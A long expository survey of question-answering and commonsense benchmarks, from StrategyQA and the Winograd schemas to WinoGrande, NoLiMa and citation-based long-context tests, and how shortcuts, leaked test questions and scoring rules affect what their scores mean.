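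*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of questions with no passage, to study reasoning steps that a question leaves unstated. A reader can tell from "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" which dates to compare. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires the same comparison without mentioning it. The paper's rule of thumb is that a question is explicit if someone can write out the reasoning using only the question's own content words, and implicit if they need new ones. By this rule, whether Rosa's dinner would suit a guest who can't eat dairy is an implicit question, because the reasoning needs the word "cheese".

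Geva and colleagues collected such questions by giving each worker a Wikipedia topic and a yes-or-no answer to write a question for. They rejected questions that were too easy for their models, which removed more than half. A model given only the remaining questions, with no paragraphs, still got 63.6% right, compared with 53.9% for always giving the more common answer. Adding paragraphs found by a search did not help, but adding the correct Wikipedia paragraphs raised the score to 70.7%.

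| Benchmark | Questions | Share needing outside knowledge | Guessing | People | Best model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCScript | 13,939 | 27.4% | 50% | 98.2% | 72.0% |
| MCScript2.0 | 19,821 | 50% | 50% | 97% | 72% |
| Cosmos QA | 35,588 | 93.8% (sample) | 25% | 94.0% | 68.4% |
| QuAIL | about 15,000 | five of nine types | 25% | no accuracy given | 55.9% |
| StrategyQA | 2,780 | all | about 50% | 87% | about 66% |

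The models in the last column date from 2018 to 2021 and are far weaker than today's, so the gaps between them and people are out of date. Interest in the benchmarks as contests has also faded, and the leaderboard on Text Machine Lab's *QuAIL* page lists its last update as June 2021. The results are still useful as evidence about the labels.

### How far to trust the labels

People often disagree about where an answer comes from. On MCScript, the five workers failed to reach a majority for 13% of the questions. On MCScript2.0, about a quarter had no majority for any single label. The researchers kept some of these under the label "text-or-script", because at least three workers thought the question was answerable but disagreed about whether the answer came from the text or from script knowledge.

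Some disagreement is unavoidable because an answer can have two sources. For example, one MCScript question asks what time of day people eat breakfast. A reader could infer the answer from the narrator's remark about waking up, or could already know it. A label records how the workers would find the answer, but a model may find it another way.

Even the makers of a benchmark can have trouble separating stated answers from unstated ones. Rogers and colleagues list causality among QuAIL's knowledge questions, but group it with the text-based ones when they report results. Averaged over the question types, BERT scored about 7 points higher on knowledge questions than on text-based ones if causality counts as knowledge, and less than 1 point higher if it doesn't. In one set of updated figures in Text Machine Lab's *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020), BERT instead scored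 higher on text-based questions, at about 60%, than on the others, including causality, at 56%. Because the gap depends so much on how causality is classified and on the training run, it is weak evidence about what BERT could infer.

A question that a person would answer from knowledge may also have clues in its wording. One program answered QuAIL's causality questions by choosing the longest option about eight times in nine and "not enough information" the rest of the time. It scored 46.8%, probably because workers wrote out the true cause in full and put less effort into the false ones. Another program, which counted how often words from the question and each option appeared close together in the passage, scored 57.8% on causality questions and slightly outscored BERT on factual ones.

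Rogers and colleagues had an expert rewrite 556 questions to remove such clues. People agreed on the answers about as well as before, but BERT's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points overall, by 27 on questions about causality, and by 39 on questions about what characters believe. Text Machine Lab concludes that workers had often taken the wording of the correct options from the text, even for knowledge questions, and made up the wrong ones.

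The scoring rule can create a gap as well. *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them* (2022) introduced FairytaleQA, a benchmark of questions about children's stories in which readers write their own answers, scored by how much wording they share with a reference answer. The best model scored 0.620 on questions with stated answers and 0.286 on the others. People scored 0.750 and 0.330, an even larger gap. The paper's explanation is that unstated answers are harder for everyone, which may be partly true. But two people who understand a story will also tend to word their answers more similarly when they copy them from the text than when they have to infer them. The model's gap therefore can't be taken as evidence of missed inferences without the human scores for comparison.

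### Questions with no answer

A model that has learned to fill every gap in a text may also fill gaps that it should leave open. If it says that Rosa's mother was on the phone, it has invented the answer. Unanswerable questions test for this error. They also make some shortcuts less useful because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, most shortcuts rely on the assumption that the answer is somewhere in the passage.

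SQuAD 2.0 extends SQuAD with questions whose paragraphs contain a plausible wrong answer but no correct one. In *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019) measured how the accuracy of BERT models varied with the number of words a question shared with its paragraph. Answerable questions tended to be harder when they shared fewer words, and unanswerable ones when they shared more. A model that treats shared words as a sign of an answer would produce both patterns.

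The control works only if the passage leaves the question open and the model has to notice that. In Cosmos QA, "None of the above" is sometimes correct because Huang and colleagues took questions that workers had found too easy and replaced the correct option with "None of the above". A model can get these questions right by rejecting three bad answers, even if the passage makes the true answer obvious.

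A program can also score high on unanswerable questions by choosing "not enough information" too often. On QuAIL, the program that identified these questions best averaged numerical representations of the words in the text, the question and each option, then picked the option most similar to the average. It got 65.9% of the unanswerable questions right but only 22.1% of all questions, which is worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues suspect that the average of a long text was vague enough to resemble "not enough information" by chance.

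Language models can have the same problem. *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) tested models that answer questions from documents found by a search. Gemma was better than the other models at recognizing unanswerable questions, but it called 28.59% of the answerable ones unanswerable. Llama 2 made that mistake on only 0.7%, but it recognized almost none of the unanswerable questions. Subtracting the rate of wrong refusals from the rate of correct ones gives a fairer score, because a model that always refuses to answer and a model that never refuses both get zero.

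The hardest questions to tell apart are unanswerable ones and those that need background knowledge. Nobody can tell from the story who phoned Rosa, but a reader asked how long the call lasted might reasonably answer "ten minutes" or that the story gives no time. Rogers and colleagues gave two volunteers a sample of QuAIL questions and measured how well their answers agreed with the question writers', on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on the same unanswerable questions rose from 0.25 when the sample included all question types to 0.83 when the researchers removed the knowledge questions.

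The researchers have given two opposite explanations. In the paper, they suggest that the volunteers treated knowledge questions as unanswerable because they did not want to guess. In a later Text Machine Lab summary, they suggest that people dislike admitting ignorance and guess when they should say that there is not enough information. On either account, people need to be told how sure they have to be before they answer. A model given the same questions without that instruction could lose points for being more or less cautious than the question writer.

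## Do tests of everyday knowledge measure everyday knowledge?

A question about a pronoun can require background knowledge without a long passage, and people seldom disagree about the answer. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed a test made up entirely of such questions. Their first example uses this sentence:

> The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.

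In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", readers take "it" to mean the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", they take "it" to mean the suitcase. The sentence does not say that a thing has to be smaller than its container, so readers have to know that already.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that mention the same two people or things and contain a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. The sentences differ in a word or two, which changes what the pronoun refers to. The schema is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the original example in 1972. In it, a town's councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence.

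Levesque and his co-authors wanted to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people chatting with it in writing can't tell that it is a machine. They objected that it rewards deception and that judges can disagree about the same conversation. A Winograd schema has one right answer, and a computer can grade the response.

### Why word statistics were supposed to fail

Pairing the sentences in a schema controls for most shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Any other clue that doesn't depend on the changed word will also be right for only one sentence of the pair. If the test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, such a clue will work half the time, which is no better than guessing.

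The only clue left is the changed word, but counting how often "big" appears near "trophy" should not help much, because trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. Levesque and colleagues called such questions "Google-proof". They thought it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer from the councillors to the demonstrators, so a program would have to work out what was going on.

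This argument holds only if the writers exclude sentences that a program could resolve without understanding them. In one bad schema, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, depending on the version. Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. In another, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program could guess that "it" is the racecar because texts often mention racecars and speed together. Levesque and colleagues suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

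A schema can also be too hard for people. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he had won," "he" refers to Bill. Changing "jealous" to "pleased" does not make Frank the obvious winner, because Frank might be pleased for Bill.

Few sentences meet all these conditions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three schemas an hour. He and his co-authors gave up on "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]" because "foolish mistake" is a common phrase. The version of the collection that most researchers use has only 273 sentences.

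### How language models solved the schemas

In 2016, six programs entered a contest based on the challenge. The first round used 60 pronoun questions, mostly taken from existing books and articles. Such questions are easier to collect than schemas but do not come in pairs. The best program got 58% right. According to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* page, nobody won a prize and there was no second round.

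Most entrants had written down the knowledge that the published examples required, and their programs did no better than chance on new examples. Even with the right knowledge, such programs could not reliably analyse the sentences. One later program solved 84.2% of the schemas when its author prepared the sentences and the relevant facts by hand, but fewer than half when software analysed the sentences.

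Language models need no such preparation. The usual method is to put each candidate in place of the pronoun and ask which version the model finds more probable:

$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \,\in\, \{A,\,B\}}{\arg\max}\; p(\text{the sentence with } c \text{ in place of the pronoun})$$

For the first example, this means comparing the probability of the sentence when it ends "because the trophy is too big" and when it ends "because the suitcase is too big". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 70.7% in 2019 without training on schemas. Later that year, researchers trained another model, RoBERTa, on a large set of similar sentences called WinoGrande, and it scored 90.1%. In two studies, people scored 86.5% and 92.1% on all or part of the collection used to test both models.

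The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a 2011 email to Davis, warning that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the schemas without solving the problem of understanding.

### Associations, loose scoring and leaked questions

Critics have offered several explanations for the models' success. The first is that some schemas contain the kind of association the rules were meant to exclude. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. One team judged that 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%, could be solved using such associations.

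Those 37 sentences explain very little of the models' success. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande, and it scored 89.7% on the whole collection and 89.5% without them. To look for subtler clues, they deleted parts of each sentence until it no longer made sense, while still giving the model the two candidates to choose between:

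| What the model received | All schemas | Without the 37 | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7% | 89.5% | 71.5% |
| Sentence with both candidates deleted | 60.7% | 58.1% | 53.1% |
| Only the part containing the pronoun | 64.9% | 59.9% | 53.1% |

A person given only "because it is too large" would have to guess and should score about 50%. The model did somewhat better on the original schemas, so they contain clues their writers missed, but these clues are too weak to explain a score near 90%.

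A second explanation is loose scoring. A model that gives the same answer to both sentences of a pair gets half the credit, even though it has ignored the word that changes the correct answer. Elazar and colleagues gave a point only when the model got both sentences right, which lowers the expected score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa's score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%.

These two scores also show what kind of mistakes the model made. If $b$ is the share of pairs in which it got both sentences right and $s$ is the share in which it got exactly one right, its ordinary accuracy is $b + s/2$. With $b = 0.794$ and an accuracy of 0.897, $s$ is 0.206. The two shares add up to 1, so the model never got both sentences in a pair wrong. In every pair it failed, it picked the same candidate for both sentences, so the changed word made no difference to its choice.

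Stricter scoring made a later model look worse too. Yamakoshi and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 on 200 pairs taken from the original schemas and from WinoGrande. It got both sentences right in 51% of pairs, or 67.3% when it reasoned step by step, compared with 94.1% for people. On single sentences, the gap was much smaller, at 82% for GPT-4 and 87% for people. (The 94.1% presumably combines several people's answers, since nobody can get a larger share of pairs right than of sentences.)

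Elazar and colleagues also suspected that RoBERTa had learned much of what it needed from WinoGrande's 40,000 training sentences. To test models without that training, they replaced the pronoun with the noun it refers to and hid the changed word. The model had to choose between "large" and "small" in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___". This requires the same knowledge about sizes, but RoBERTa and two similar models did no better than chance when they had to get both sentences in a pair right. Elazar and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent progress came from training on schemas.

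The last explanation is that models had already seen the questions. Levesque and colleagues had called the schemas Google-proof because they assumed nobody had posted the answers online, but Davis's collection has been on the web since the early days of the challenge. GPT-3, which scored 88.3%, had some of the questions in its training text. Leaks can't fully explain the high scores, though. Another benchmark, WNLI, drew its test questions from schemas that had never been published, and by June 2019 a model had scored 89% on it.

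Davis and Morgenstern, who helped create the challenge, wrote the 2022 paper on its defeat with Kocijan and other colleagues. They conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to because people seem to use it. They also point out that the schemas cover little of everyday life. Only one requires reasoning about what somebody believes another person knows, and hardly any concern crafts or farming.

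The critics' evidence is strongest against the early models and does not show that later ones lack common sense. Everyday knowledge is also hard to separate from word associations. People write about repairing roofs because roofs are worth repairing, so a model that has learned the phrase has arguably learned part of that fact. But it may be unable to use the fact in a sentence where the usual association suggests the wrong answer.

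### WinoGrande and the filter

WinoGrande tried to fix the schemas by collecting many more of them and removing the easy ones. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the sentences. Each worker received a random topic from a WikiHow article, so that the sentences would vary, and instructions to avoid word associations. Other workers checked that people could easily answer the questions. This produced about 44,000 sentences.

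Next came adversarial filtering, which means removing the questions that a chosen model can solve. The team's program, AfLite, works in four steps:

1. A trained RoBERTa model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The program trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each using a different random part of the data.
3. It finds the questions that more than 75% of the classifiers answer correctly and discards the easiest of them.
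4. It repeats the process with the questions that remain.

The classifiers are too simple to reason about trophies and suitcases. If most of them can solve a question after training on other questions, that question probably follows a pattern in the dataset. For example, sentences about advanced rock climbing are more often about strong people than weak ones. Filtering out such questions left 12,282.

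It seems to have partly worked. In the table above, RoBERTa scored only 53.1% on WinoGrande sentences with parts deleted, so few of the clues that such deletions can reveal were left. But other clues survived. In one example, a doctor has diagnosed Justin as bipolar and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. A model can connect "nerves" with "anxiety" and answer "Robert". Neither test would detect this clue, because deleting the names or the first sentence would destroy it.

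Other WinoGrande questions are badly written. In one, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. In another, two duellists chose a knife over a gun because one of the weapons could "partially injure" them, and the question is which weapon that was. Kocijan and colleagues call this question hard to understand.

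The filter also broke up many of the pairs. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions have lost their twin. This weakens the design because the filter discards the sentence the classifiers could solve, so the one that remains is more likely to be the one in which the obvious association is wrong. A model could then score better by learning another shortcut, which is to avoid the obvious answer.

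A model called UNICORN soon reached 91.2% on the filtered benchmark, close to the 94% that people scored.

### Three other benchmarks and the repaired versions

Three other widely used benchmarks test everyday knowledge without relying on pronouns. HellaSwag describes the beginning of an everyday situation and offers four continuations, only one of them plausible. Physical IQA is about what people can do with objects and what physics allows. Social IQA is about people's intentions, their reactions and what is likely to happen next.

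Each test could include a question about Rosa's burned soup. A HellaSwag question might stop the story when she finds the smoke and ask what happens next, with ordering a pizza and watering the smoke among the options. A Physical IQA question might offer two ways to clear the smoke from the kitchen, and a Social IQA question might ask how Rosa felt. These questions require little reading and mostly test knowledge of what kitchens and people are like.

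The answer to such a question also depends on who is asked. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) cites studies in which the official answers clashed with people's preferences or varied between populations. The original schemas have this problem too. In one, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader has to decide who is "hurt" and who is "ungrateful". Kocijan and colleagues note that this schema may not work as well in countries where college is almost free.

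Researchers have since revised all four benchmarks, either by rewording the questions or by removing bad ones:

| Benchmark | Options | Questions | Repaired version | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 2 | about 1,000 | WinoWhat (reworded) | about 1,000 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | about 10,000 | GoldenSwag (filtered) | about 1,500 |
| Social IQA | 3 | about 2,000 | Filtered Social IQA | about 1,300 |
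| Physical IQA | 2 | about 2,000 | Physical IQA-RUP (reworded) | about 1,800 |

GoldenSwag keeps only about 15% of HellaSwag's questions. WinoWhat paraphrases WinoGrande's sentences, so a model that relies on their exact wording should lose its advantage.

### What the scores predict

A test has criterion validity if its scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. If Social IQA measures social common sense, a model that does well on it should also be good at working out what people in a conversation want. Checking a benchmark for bad questions is not enough to show how well its scores predict this.

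Gevers and Daelemans tested this on 23 models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran each model on the four benchmarks, the four repaired versions and eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge. They also ran three control tests, one on grammar, one on mathematics and logic, and one on graduate-level questions, to see whether the everyday-knowledge scores added information beyond a general measure of a model's ability.

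The models scored the given options instead of writing answers, and Gevers and Daelemans adjusted the scores for each option's length. Four of the tasks use the same few labels over and over, such as names of emotions, and a model may favour a label whatever the text says. For these tasks, they subtracted the probability the model gave the label when it had no text to judge:

$$\text{Score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \text{N/A})$$

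They then compared how the tests ranked the models, using Spearman's correlation. For $n$ models without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on two tests, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Most of the repairs hardly changed the ranking, but WinoWhat did. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from about 0.92 for the four originals to about 0.75 for the repaired versions, mainly because of WinoWhat. The new ranking did not predict other results any better. WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.883 with a task about false beliefs, compared with only 0.351 for WinoWhat. For the other three benchmarks, Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable sign that the repaired version predicted better.

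The repairs may still have helped. A bad question that every model can answer raises all the scores without changing the models' order. Removing such questions measures more accurately how much each model can do, but comparing rankings can't detect that improvement.

Overall, the benchmarks predicted performance on the eight tasks poorly. A benchmark's average correlation with the tasks ranged from 0.25 for WinoWhat to 0.38 for Physical IQA on accuracy, and from 0.08 to 0.21 on macro-F1, which gives each answer category equal weight. A model's rank typically differed by about six positions between a benchmark and a task. Shuffling 23 models at random would change it by 7.7 positions on average, so the benchmark rankings were only a little better than a random order. The three best models on a benchmark and the three best on a task usually had about one model in common.

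These averages combine tasks with very different results. Statistically significant positive correlations occurred mainly on two tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP. In False Beliefs, a model has to track what a character wrongly believes. In TRIP, it has to follow how objects change and notice when a sequence of actions is physically impossible. Accuracy at identifying kinds of sarcasm was also related to the benchmark scores. But models that did better on some of the benchmarks had lower macro-F1 scores on implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it.

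Gevers and Daelemans also tried to predict how well models from an unfamiliar family would do. They fitted a formula to five of the six families and applied it to the one left out, repeating this for each family. One version of the formula used only model size and the control tests, and another added the everyday-knowledge scores. They measured its success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average, and negative for doing worse.

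| Task | Items | $R^2$ for accuracy, with everyday-knowledge scores |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | about 192 | 0.48 (−0.28 without them) |
| TRIP, physical plausibility | about 100 | 0.45 (0.04 without them) |
| Presupposition | about 201 | 0.24 |
| TimeDial, time in conversations | 60 | positive |
| Implicature | about 121 | not positive |
| Indirect Requests | about 64 | not positive |
| SARC7, sarcasm | about 100 | negative |
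| CEI, speakers' emotions and attitudes | 31 | negative |

The everyday-knowledge scores clearly helped with the first two tasks. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these most resemble the benchmarks, since both require choosing the option that fits a character's beliefs or a series of physical changes. Implicature, presupposition and indirect requests depend more on context and on what the speaker intends.

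It is less clear that the benchmarks measure common sense in particular. None of the correlations was statistically significant after adjusting for model size, model family and the control tests. Some were still large, though, and 23 models are too few to separate so many influences. If the benchmarks measured distinct kinds of common sense, Social IQA would predict social tasks best, and HellaSwag and Physical IQA would predict physical ones best. But overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks of the matching kind than with other tasks.

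The tasks themselves may explain some of the failures. CEI has only 31 items, so a model that is right half the time can easily score nine points too high or too low by luck, which would make any ranking less reliable. This explanation is weaker for implicature and presupposition, which have more items. The models are also old, released between 2022 and 2024, and the researchers did not let them reason before they answered. A study of today's best models might find a different pattern, but it would be hard to do with these benchmarks if most scores were near the maximum.

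### Right once and right every time

Ordinary accuracy on easy questions is less informative for newer models, so *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models get such questions right. It has 544 prompts, some with images, in groups of four similar ones. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote them by looking for questions that people can answer without special knowledge but that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four attempts. This is adversarial filtering again, but with some of the strongest models available instead of simple classifiers.

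The best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The same five models solved every group of questions at least once in four attempts, so they could do the tasks, but not every time.

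Visual perception accounts for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. We can't tell directly from the 73% how much of the drop from about 97% to 86% is visual.

Very few of the prompts test the kind of knowledge that Winograd schemas were about. Only 16 of the 544 belong to the category for common sense and physical reasoning, so a model could get all of those wrong and still score 97%. Another eight concern causes and hypothetical situations.

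## What happens when the question and the passage share no words?

"Who burned dinner?" shares no words with Rosa's story, so a model has to connect burning with a stove and smoke rather than search the text for the question's words. This is a weak test in a three-sentence story, because the model has few other sentences to choose from. Researchers make it harder by hiding the relevant sentence in a long text.

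### A needle in a haystack

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model about the needle. Researchers vary the length of the text and the position of the needle to find out how much of a long input the model can use.

In the usual version, the question repeats words from the needle. If the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, the question is who lives next to the Semper Opera House. No other sentence mentions the building, so the model only has to find the phrase again. Language models are especially good at this, because they process text with a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with earlier ones, and a repeated phrase produces a strong match. When Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions of this kind,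 it got 98.5% right in texts of 32,000 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 32,000 tokens, or 32K, is about a third of a novel.)

They then kept the needle and changed the question to "Which character has been to Dresden?" The text doesn't mention Dresden, but the opera house is there, and anyone who lives next to it must have been to the city. A two-step version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model also needs to know that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles are about diet. For example, if Yuki has been vegan for years, Yuki is the character who can't eat fish-based meals.

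Modarressi and colleagues chose 28 pairs of keywords by hand, such as the opera house and Dresden, and put the needles in two word orders to make 58 questions. They avoided "Cambridge" as a clue to the United Kingdom because other countries have a Cambridge. They also avoided place names whose spelling reveals the language. A program picked each character's name at random from names that did not occur in the haystack.

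They built the haystacks from short snippets of ten books, so that a model could not rely on remembering a book. They removed sentences with words too similar to the question's keywords, then used Llama 3.3 70B to flag passages that might suggest another answer, and checked those by hand. With five haystacks and 26 positions for each needle, they ran 7,540 tests on every model at each length.

To check that the questions really shared few words with the needles, they measured

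$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{words in the question that also occur in the relevant text}}{\text{words in the question}}.$$

The overlap was 0.905 for the standard needle test and 0.069 for NoLiMa. BABILong, which hides short stories in long books, was in between at 0.553. A benchmark of questions about very long documents had an overlap of 0.966, but that figure is less informative because it includes matches anywhere in the document, and a long document contains most common words.

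NoLiMa rules out lexical matching, but a model could still match by association. Many texts mention the Semper Opera House and Dresden together, so a model could answer by finding the name closest to something associated with Dresden, without inferring that a person who lives in a place has been there. A needle saying that Yuki had always wanted to see the Semper Opera House would help distinguish association from inference, but NoLiMa has no needles of that kind.

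### How scores fall with length

A model may fail these questions even in a short text, so Modarressi and colleagues first calculate a base score. They test each question in texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, take the best of the three results, and average over the questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{58}\sum_{q=1}^{58} \max_{L \in \{250,\,500,\,1000\}} s_q(L),$$

where $s_q(L)$ is the model's accuracy on question $q$ at length $L$. The effective length is the longest tested length at which the model still scores above 85% of $B$. GPT-4o has a base score of 99.3, so its threshold is 84.4. It scored 89.2 at 8K and 81.6 at 16K, which makes its effective length 8K, though it accepts texts of 128K.

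| Model | Base score | 1K | 8K | 32K | 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 | 16K |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 | 8K |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 94.4 | 90.1 | 68.2 | 48.4 | not tested | 2K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 72.1 | 42.7 | not tested | 2K |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 85.4 | 61.7 | 29.8 | not tested | 4K |
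| GPT-4o mini | 84.8 | 67.7 | 32.6 | 13.7 | not tested | under 1K |

Of the 13 models in the main experiment, 11 scored less than half their base score at 32K tokens. The older Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 16K tokens on BABILong but only 2K on NoLiMa, using the same 85% rule for both.

A model with a longer effective length is not necessarily more accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a longer effective length than Llama 3.3 70B but gave fewer correct answers at 8K and 32K. Its base score was lower, so its threshold was lower too.

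Longer texts lowered scores more on two-step questions than on one-step questions. GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3 on both kinds, but at 32K tokens it scored 79.8 on one-step questions and 57.4 on two-step ones. Models also did worse when the needle mentioned the opera house before Yuki. Modarressi and colleagues suggest this is because a model reads from left to right and, when it reaches "Semper Opera House", has not yet seen a name to connect with it.

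Letting models reason before answering helped, but on the ten hardest questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still fell from a base score of 99.9 to 31.1 at 32K tokens.

### Putting the shared words back

The decline might have had nothing to do with shared words, since any question could become harder in a longer text. Modarressi and colleagues therefore put some shared words back. In one version, the question named the opera house directly. In another, it still asked about Dresden or Saxony but listed four names to choose from, three from the haystack and one from the needle. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

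| Question | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the opera house | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One step | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One step, with four names | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Two steps | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two steps, with four names | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

The four names contain no information about where the opera house is, yet providing them raised the model's score on two-step questions at 32K from 25.9% to 87.2%. Guessing among four options would give only 25%. The model evidently had the knowledge and could use it once it had names to look for. But the correct name occurs only once, in a sentence that doesn't belong to any of the books, so part of the gain may come from the model choosing it because it looks out of place.

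Shared words can also mislead, as they did in Jia and Liang's experiments. Modarressi and colleagues added a sentence, far from the needle, saying that the daily newspaper had an article about Dresden. GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8K to 1K.

### Asking for the line as well as the answer

A model that answers "Yuki" may have guessed or picked the name for a bad reason. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) number the lines of the haystack and ask the model to cite every line its answer relies on. They count a response as fully correct only if both the answer and the citation are right.

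They used NoLiMa's needles about veganism and lactose intolerance, in texts of up to a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens). At that length, when the models didn't have to cite anything, GPT-5 correctly answered all 16 one-step questions and 15 of the 16 two-step ones. Gemini 3 Flash got 16 and 13, and the open model GLM-5.2 got only 8 and 4.

These scores are far above those in the original paper, but the questions were probably easier. Even GPT-4o got 14 of 16 two-step questions right at 500,000 characters, close to its limit, while it scored 56.0 on all of NoLiMa near the same limit. There were also only 16 questions per length, so one answer changes a score by more than six points.

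Asking for citations also changed the answers. Claude Sonnet and Gemini models often did better when they had to cite a line, with gains of 9 to 19 points in some long texts. GPT-4o did much worse, falling from 14 correct two-step answers to 7 in texts of 200,000 characters. This may be partly because the prompt that asked for citations also told models to use only the text and to answer "NA" if it did not contain the answer. For example, a two-step question might be who can't eat brandade, and if the text doesn't say that brandade contains fish, a model that followed the prompt literally would answer "NA".

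The two-needle version removes this problem by adding a second sentence explaining that brandade is made with salted cod. Gemini 3 Flash cited both sentences almost every time, and GPT-5 cited each at least 95% of the time. GPT-4o cited the sentence about the vegan 71.3% of the time and the one about brandade only 20.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similar, at 64.6% and 21.4%. A model that already knows what brandade is doesn't need the second sentence, so leaving it out could be an accurate account of how the model got its answer, though Banerjee and colleagues treat the omission as a failure to find or credit the second piece of evidence.

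A false second needle tests that explanation by contradicting what the model has learned. For example, the text claims that falafel contains minced lamb or that black coffee is brewed in milk. A model that relies on what it has learned about falafel won't conclude that a vegan couldn't eat it. On average across the models, answer accuracy fell from 76.2% with a true second needle to 69.2% with a false one, and the share of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Answer accuracy fell by about 16 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but little or not at all for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

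So most correct answers stayed correct when the text contradicted stored knowledge, but this doesn't prove that the models relied on the claim about falafel. The vegan may be the only person in the text with a dietary restriction, and a model could name that person without relying on the claim. The citations should show when this happens, and about a third of the correct answers did lack a full set of them. Banerjee and colleagues write that the gap between the two scores widens when the text contradicts stored knowledge, but in their averages it is slightly smaller with false needles (25.2 points) than with true ones (26.3).

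### When a program searches first

In many systems, a search program picks out the passages that look most relevant, and the model reads only those. The program usually turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This is more flexible than matching words, because the numbers for "vegan" and "fish-based meals" can be close even though the two phrases share no words.

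Banerjee and colleagues measured how much text such a search has to return before it has included the necessary evidence for every question:

| Length of text | One-step questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 characters | 350 characters | 1,956 characters |
| 100,000 characters | 2,452 characters | 20,567 characters |
| 1,000,000 characters | 22,910 characters | 202,412 characters |

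For two-step questions, the search had to return about a fifth of the text, whatever its length, which removes much of the benefit of searching. The two-step figures are high partly because the search had to find two needles, and all of the figures depend on the hardest question in the set.

Searching by words worked less well than searching by meaning. *CoRA-Bench* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, 2026) let search programs keep up to 64,000 tokens from NoLiMa-style texts of about 128,600 tokens. The program that compared meanings kept the needle 90.8% of the time, while the one that compared words kept it 46.7%, no better than keeping half the text at random.

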